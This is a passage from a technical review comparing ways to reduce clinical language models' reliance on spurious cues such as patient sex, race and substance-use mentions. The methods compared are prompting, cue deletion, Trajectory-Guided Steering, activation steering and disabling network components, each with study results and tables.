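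Mu and Chen also tested the trained models on older notes from MIMIC-III. For each encoder and layer, the best version of CAST had a higher F1 than ordinary fine-tuning, though for Longformer at layer 8 every version had a slightly lower AUROC. Both collections come from the same Boston hospital, and the autoencoders had trained on notes from both. A formatting cue is most likely to mislead a model at a hospital that uses different templates, and CAST has not yet been tested on notes from such a hospital.

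## Correcting predictions after training

CAST and the other training remedies require fine-tuning the model. A hospital that only prompts a generative model can't use them, but it can change the prompt. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can also adjust the model's calculations as it answers. Almost all the evidence on these last two methods comes from generative models, not encoders.

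### Prompts that reduced false reports of drug use

In their 2025 study of social-history notes, Sakib and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B often reported drug use for patients who only drank or smoked. They tried several changes to the prompt. One version added three worked examples, and another added up to eight. The chain-of-thought version kept the three examples and asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The warning version told it to judge each behaviour separately, to extract only explicit statements, and to answer "none" if the note did not mention drugs. The table gives the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model reported drug use.

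| Prompt | Drinking documented (145 notes) | Not documented (222) | Smoking documented (162) | Not documented (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66% | 29% | 61% | 30% |
| Three examples | 48% | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| Up to eight examples | 46% | 11% | 30% | 20% |
| Warnings | 41% | 5% | 30% | 11% |
| Chain-of-thought, three examples | 34% | 7% | 26% | 11% |

Chain-of-thought prompting worked best on drinkers' and smokers' notes. For drinkers, the rate fell from 66% to 34%, but the three examples alone had already lowered it to 48%, so the request for reasoning accounts for about 14 of the 32 points. Chain-of-thought also helped Qwen (63% to 29%) and the medical model Med42 (67% to 48%), which hardly responded to warnings.

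Warnings lowered the large Llama model's rates in every group of notes, but the gap between drinkers' notes and the rest shrank only from 37 points to 35. The warnings may simply have made the model less likely to report drug use overall. With chain-of-thought, the gap was 27 points.

A model that answered "none" for every note would score 0% on this measure, the best possible result. Sakib and colleagues do not report how much real drug use the models missed under each prompt, so some of the improvement may have come from missing more real cases.

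### Why chain-of-thought failed on discharge summaries

In 2026, Sakib and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on the i2b2 discharge summaries, asking Llama 3.1 8B about 16 conditions. It corrected 35.7% of the model's errors but made 47.5% of its correct predictions wrong. The published rates and totals imply that the model started with about 2,200 errors and 14,700 correct predictions. Chain-of-thought therefore corrected roughly 800 predictions and introduced about 7,000 new errors, which would lower accuracy from 87% to about 50%.

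Part of the contrast with the drug-use result must come from the scoring. The 2026 study counted both false positives and false negatives, so a prompt that made the model miss real illnesses would lower the score there but not in the earlier study.

The answer options may matter even more. The model could answer "Questionable", but this was always wrong because the researchers had excluded the few summaries that experts judged questionable. The prompt told the model to reason about the evidence for and against each diagnosis and to consider implicit indicators, which could easily lead it to hedge. Replies without a recognisable final answer also counted as wrong. The paper does not report what share of the broken predictions were hedges or unreadable replies.

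The tasks also differ, since a social-history note is short and often mentions drug use directly, whereas a discharge summary contains far more text from which a model can draw unsupported inferences. The 2026 prompt also had no worked examples. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks, and 82 of them did worse with chain-of-thought than without it. In the four models examined more closely, the relative loss grew with the length of the reasoning.

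Model size is a less convincing explanation. Weaker models generally lost more in Wu and colleagues' tests, but Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points with chain-of-thought and the 70B version lost 4.0. None of the 95 models lost as much as 10 points on average. Scores on a single task can fall much further than an average over 87 tasks, but a fall of 37 points looks more like a problem with the answer format than a failure to interpret the notes. Rerunning the test with only "Yes" and "No" as options would be an easy way to check this.

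Milder instructions did less damage on the same summaries. Telling the model to rely strictly on documented clinical findings corrected 12.9% of errors but made 2.8% of correct predictions wrong. Telling it to be objective corrected 20.5% of errors and made 3.6% of correct predictions wrong. Both instructions still reduced the total number of correct predictions, by 126 and 83, because the model had started with far more correct predictions than errors.

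### Telling a model to ignore a cue, or removing the cue

Results on other clinical tasks are also mixed. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) found that structured prompts help some models on some clinical tasks and harm others. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign urgency levels to emergency patients, then swapped each patient's name and gender. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered agreement with human triage in all five models, and in four of them the swap changed the urgency level more often.

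Removing the patient's name, age and gender worked far better. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of answers that changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as between repeated runs on identical text. This was to be expected, because the two versions differed only in the deleted details. Agreement with human triage fell by only 2.3%, which is a more useful finding. But the details were easy to delete because they sat in separate fields. In ordinary notes, Minot and colleagues found that words such as "hysterectomy" also reveal a patient's sex.

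Telling a model to ignore a detail is a poor substitute for deleting it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not about medicine, found that such instructions mostly reduced racial and gender bias but moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when they had no information about race or gender.

More capable models are also affected. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented patients. A single stigmatising sentence, such as a remark that a patient "is insisting" on a pain score, shifted treatment choices, often towards less intensive care. Longer reasoning partly reduced the effect. Having the models first rewrite the note in neutral language was less effective, even though the prompt defined the kinds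 of language to remove. The study tested treatment choices, not classification labels, and its cues were whole phrases, but the results suggest that longer reasoning can't be relied on to remove a cue's influence.

### How Trajectory-Guided Steering works

Trajectory-Guided Steering, which Sakib and colleagues introduced in October 2026, adjusts the scores of the possible answers without changing the prompt. It does so only for some documents, and it does not require knowing which cue is misleading the model.

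The model first reads the whole prompt without writing anything. At each layer, the method takes the vector at the last position and passes it through the model's own output layer, as if the calculation ended there. This gives a score for every token, including "Yes" and "No". The margin at layer ℓ is

m(ℓ) = score of "Yes" − score of "No"

A positive margin favours "Yes", and its size shows how strongly. The series of margins from layer to layer is the trajectory.

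The method then compares two points on the trajectory, the final margin at the last layer and an early margin from about where the model starts to commit to an answer. This early point is taken as two layers before the first sharp drop in uncertainty between "Yes" and "No". For Llama 3.1 8B, the median was layer 14. The shape of the trajectory determines the correction e.

| Shape | Test | Correction e | Share of predictions |
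|---|---|---|---|
| Growing conviction | Same sign, and the margin grows in size by more than τ | Early margin | 47% |
| Static conviction, favouring "Yes" | Same sign, with growth of τ or less | Minus the early margin | 13% |
| Static conviction, favouring "No" | Same sign, with growth of τ or less | 0 | 40%, with the row below |
| Internal conflict | Opposite signs | 0 | |

When the model writes its answer, the method adds αe to the score of "Yes" and subtracts αe from the score of "No". If m is the margin the model would otherwise have had at that point, the new margin is

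m′ = m + 2αe

In the main experiment, α and τ were both 0.5.

Suppose a summary lists insulin prescriptions and the question is whether the patient has diabetes. In this invented example, the early margin is +0.8 and the final margin is +2.0. The signs agree and the margin has grown by 1.2, more than 0.5, so e is +0.8. If the model would have answered "No" with a margin of −0.3, the correction changes the margin to −0.3 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.5, and the answer becomes "Yes".

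If the final margin had been only +1.1, the method would have counted the growth of 0.3 as static and set e to −0.8. This would have changed a weak "Yes" with a margin of +0.6 to a "No" with a margin of −0.2. If the final margin had been −0.4, the method would not have changed the answer.

The rule opposes a static "Yes" because, among trajectories of this shape, the margins for correct answers tended to keep growing while those for errors did not. The rule is one-sided, though, because it never opposes a static "No".

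Reinforcement is harder to understand. The early and final margins already favour the same answer, so a push in that direction helps only if the model would otherwise write something else. Sakib and colleagues report that this happened in most of the errors with a growing trajectory, but they do not explain why. The model may have written "Questionable", which the margin does not include. The push raises "Yes" relative to both "Questionable" and "No", so some corrections may have only replaced "Questionable" with "Yes". Forcing the model to choose between "Yes" and "No" would be a simpler way to do that. The researchers tried this and found that it left all existing yes-or-no answers unchanged, but they do not report how many errors it fixed.

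### How much the steering helped

On the discharge summaries, the method corrected 17.7% of errors but made 1.3% of correct predictions wrong. That comes to about 390 corrections and 190 new mistakes, a net gain of 201 correct predictions, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Diabetes and hypertension account for 152 of the 201, and five of the 16 conditions had a net loss.

The model's answers also became less dependent on the patient's sex. The share of answers that changed when the prompt gave the other sex fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. Across all conditions it fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%, and for high triglycerides and venous insufficiency it rose by more than 3 percentage points.

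Trajectory-Guided Steering had much more success with errors that depended on the patient's sex than with other errors, and close calls don't explain the difference. If the sex-dependent errors had been close calls, one of the controls, a uniform push towards the right answer, should have fixed them more easily than the others. It fixed the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 13.7% and 14.8%.

Choosing which documents to correct was essential. When the researchers applied a correction to every document, the share of correct "Yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. Adding a constant to the score of "Yes" or "No" in every document made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right at every strength they tried.

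The researchers also compared Trajectory-Guided Steering with two existing methods that add a vector to the model's internal state. Contrastive activation addition takes the average difference between the model's states on paired prompts and adds it for every document. FairSteer adds its vector only when a trained detector finds signs of bias. Both need paired examples that differ in the cue, so the researchers set aside 30% of the documents for training. On the remaining 70%, contrastive activation addition had a net gain of 3 predictions and FairSteer 19, compared with 146 for Trajectory-Guided Steering.

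Vectors from paired examples have done better on a different problem. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant facts to mathematics problems, which lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 46.1%. Adding such a vector raised it to 52.7%, but the paper's own method, which edits the model's weights, reached 61.5%.

### Other models, other datasets and the choice of settings

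Trajectory-Guided Steering produced a net gain in every combination of model and dataset that Sakib and colleagues tried, but they had to adjust its strength, α.

| Model and task | α | Errors fixed | Correct predictions broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 conditions | 0.5 | 17.7% | 1.3% | 201 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 conditions | 0.5 | 8.5% | 0.2% | 178 |
| Qwen3 8B, 16 conditions | 2.0 | 22.3% | 0.2% | 414 |
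| Llama 3.1 8B, criteria for clinical trials | 0.5 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, drug use in social histories | 1.0 | 78.9% | 2.7% | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions about research abstracts | 1.0 | 34.5% | 4.9% | 35 |

The drug-use result is the best evidence that the method works on more than one cue. With steering, the share of the model's predictions that changed when mentions of alcohol and smoking were deleted fell from 31.7% to 16.8%. On the trial criteria, the share of answers that changed with the patient's sex fell only from 37.2% to 33.9%. For Mistral and Qwen, the paper reports the errors that were fixed but not whether the patient's sex had less effect on the answers.

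With a poor choice of α, the method can break more predictions than it fixes. This happened on the drug-use notes at every setting with α at 0.5 or below, so a hospital that reused the settings from the discharge summaries would have got slightly worse predictions. On the discharge summaries, the net gain peaked at 201 predictions and fell to 21 when α was 1.0. τ mattered much less.

Sakib and colleagues chose the reported settings on the same documents they used for testing, which usually overstates a method's performance. They therefore repeated the selection on 30% of the documents and tested on the rest. The selection produced the same settings for the discharge summaries, and the net gain for drug use and research abstracts was positive in all 200 random splits, so the overstatement was evidently small. A hospital would still need some labelled notes of its own to choose α, though it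 would not need to name a cue.

All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and nobody has shown that the trajectories of larger models have the same useful shapes. The method also requires a fixed list of short answers and access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services don't normally offer. An encoder classifier has such a list, but its output layer is trained only on the top layer's vector, so reading a label from earlier layers might need some adaptation. Even with the correction, changing the patient's sex changed more than a third of the answers about hypertension.

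### Switching off attention heads and internal features

Another way to intervene is to disable the part of the network that passes on the cue. In GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the "label heads" that carried the effect of actors' names to the final prediction.

| Test reviews | All heads active | Label heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original actor | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, "bad" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
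| Positive, "good" actor | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative, original actor | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, "good" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative, "bad" actor | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original actors barely changed, so the rest of the network could classify those reviews about as well without the disabled heads. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the "good" actor.

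The planted names made this unusually easy. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted them in fewer training reviews, their effect was spread over more of the network. Natural cues are often weaker than planted ones, so their effects may also be more widely spread. Later heads can also compensate for disabled ones.

A clinical experiment suggests that this is an obstacle in practice. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features for race in two small Gemma 2 models. When the smaller model generated fictional patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Switching off one feature lowered this share to 46%, while a prompt warning against stereotypes lowered it to 64%.

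The ranking reversed when the models had to judge real notes and pain cases. Switching off all the identified race features changed the margin between "Yes" and "No" by less than 3%, and in three of five tests it left the gap between Black and white patients unchanged. Prompting the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected, pushing the answers for white patients towards "Yes". Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks, so removing one would damage the other.

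They also found a reason not to rely on a model's own explanations. Strengthening the feature for Black patients made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, but their written reasoning never mentioned race.

### What each method needs to know about the cue

| Method | Knowledge of the cue | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | None | Longer outputs |
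| Warnings in the prompt | The type of false inference | None |
| Deleting the cue | The exact words or fields | A way to find every mention |
| Contrastive activation addition, FairSteer | Enough to build paired examples | Access to internal vectors |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | None | Access to internal vectors, short fixed answers, labelled notes for tuning |
| Disabling attention heads | None in principle, though the test used planted names | Access to the network, and a cue that few heads carry |
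| Switching off race features | The concept to remove | A sparse autoencoder with labelled features |

Deletion is the most dependable of these methods when the developer knows the cue and can remove it without losing medical evidence. Trajectory-Guided Steering is the better candidate when the cue is unknown, but its effect on any particular cue is then hard to check. Sakib and colleagues could measure the drop in reliance on the patient's sex only because they already knew which word to swap. A hospital that did not suspect a particular word could count the errors the method fixed, but it would not know whether the model had stopped relying on a spurious word or had become more accurate for another reason.
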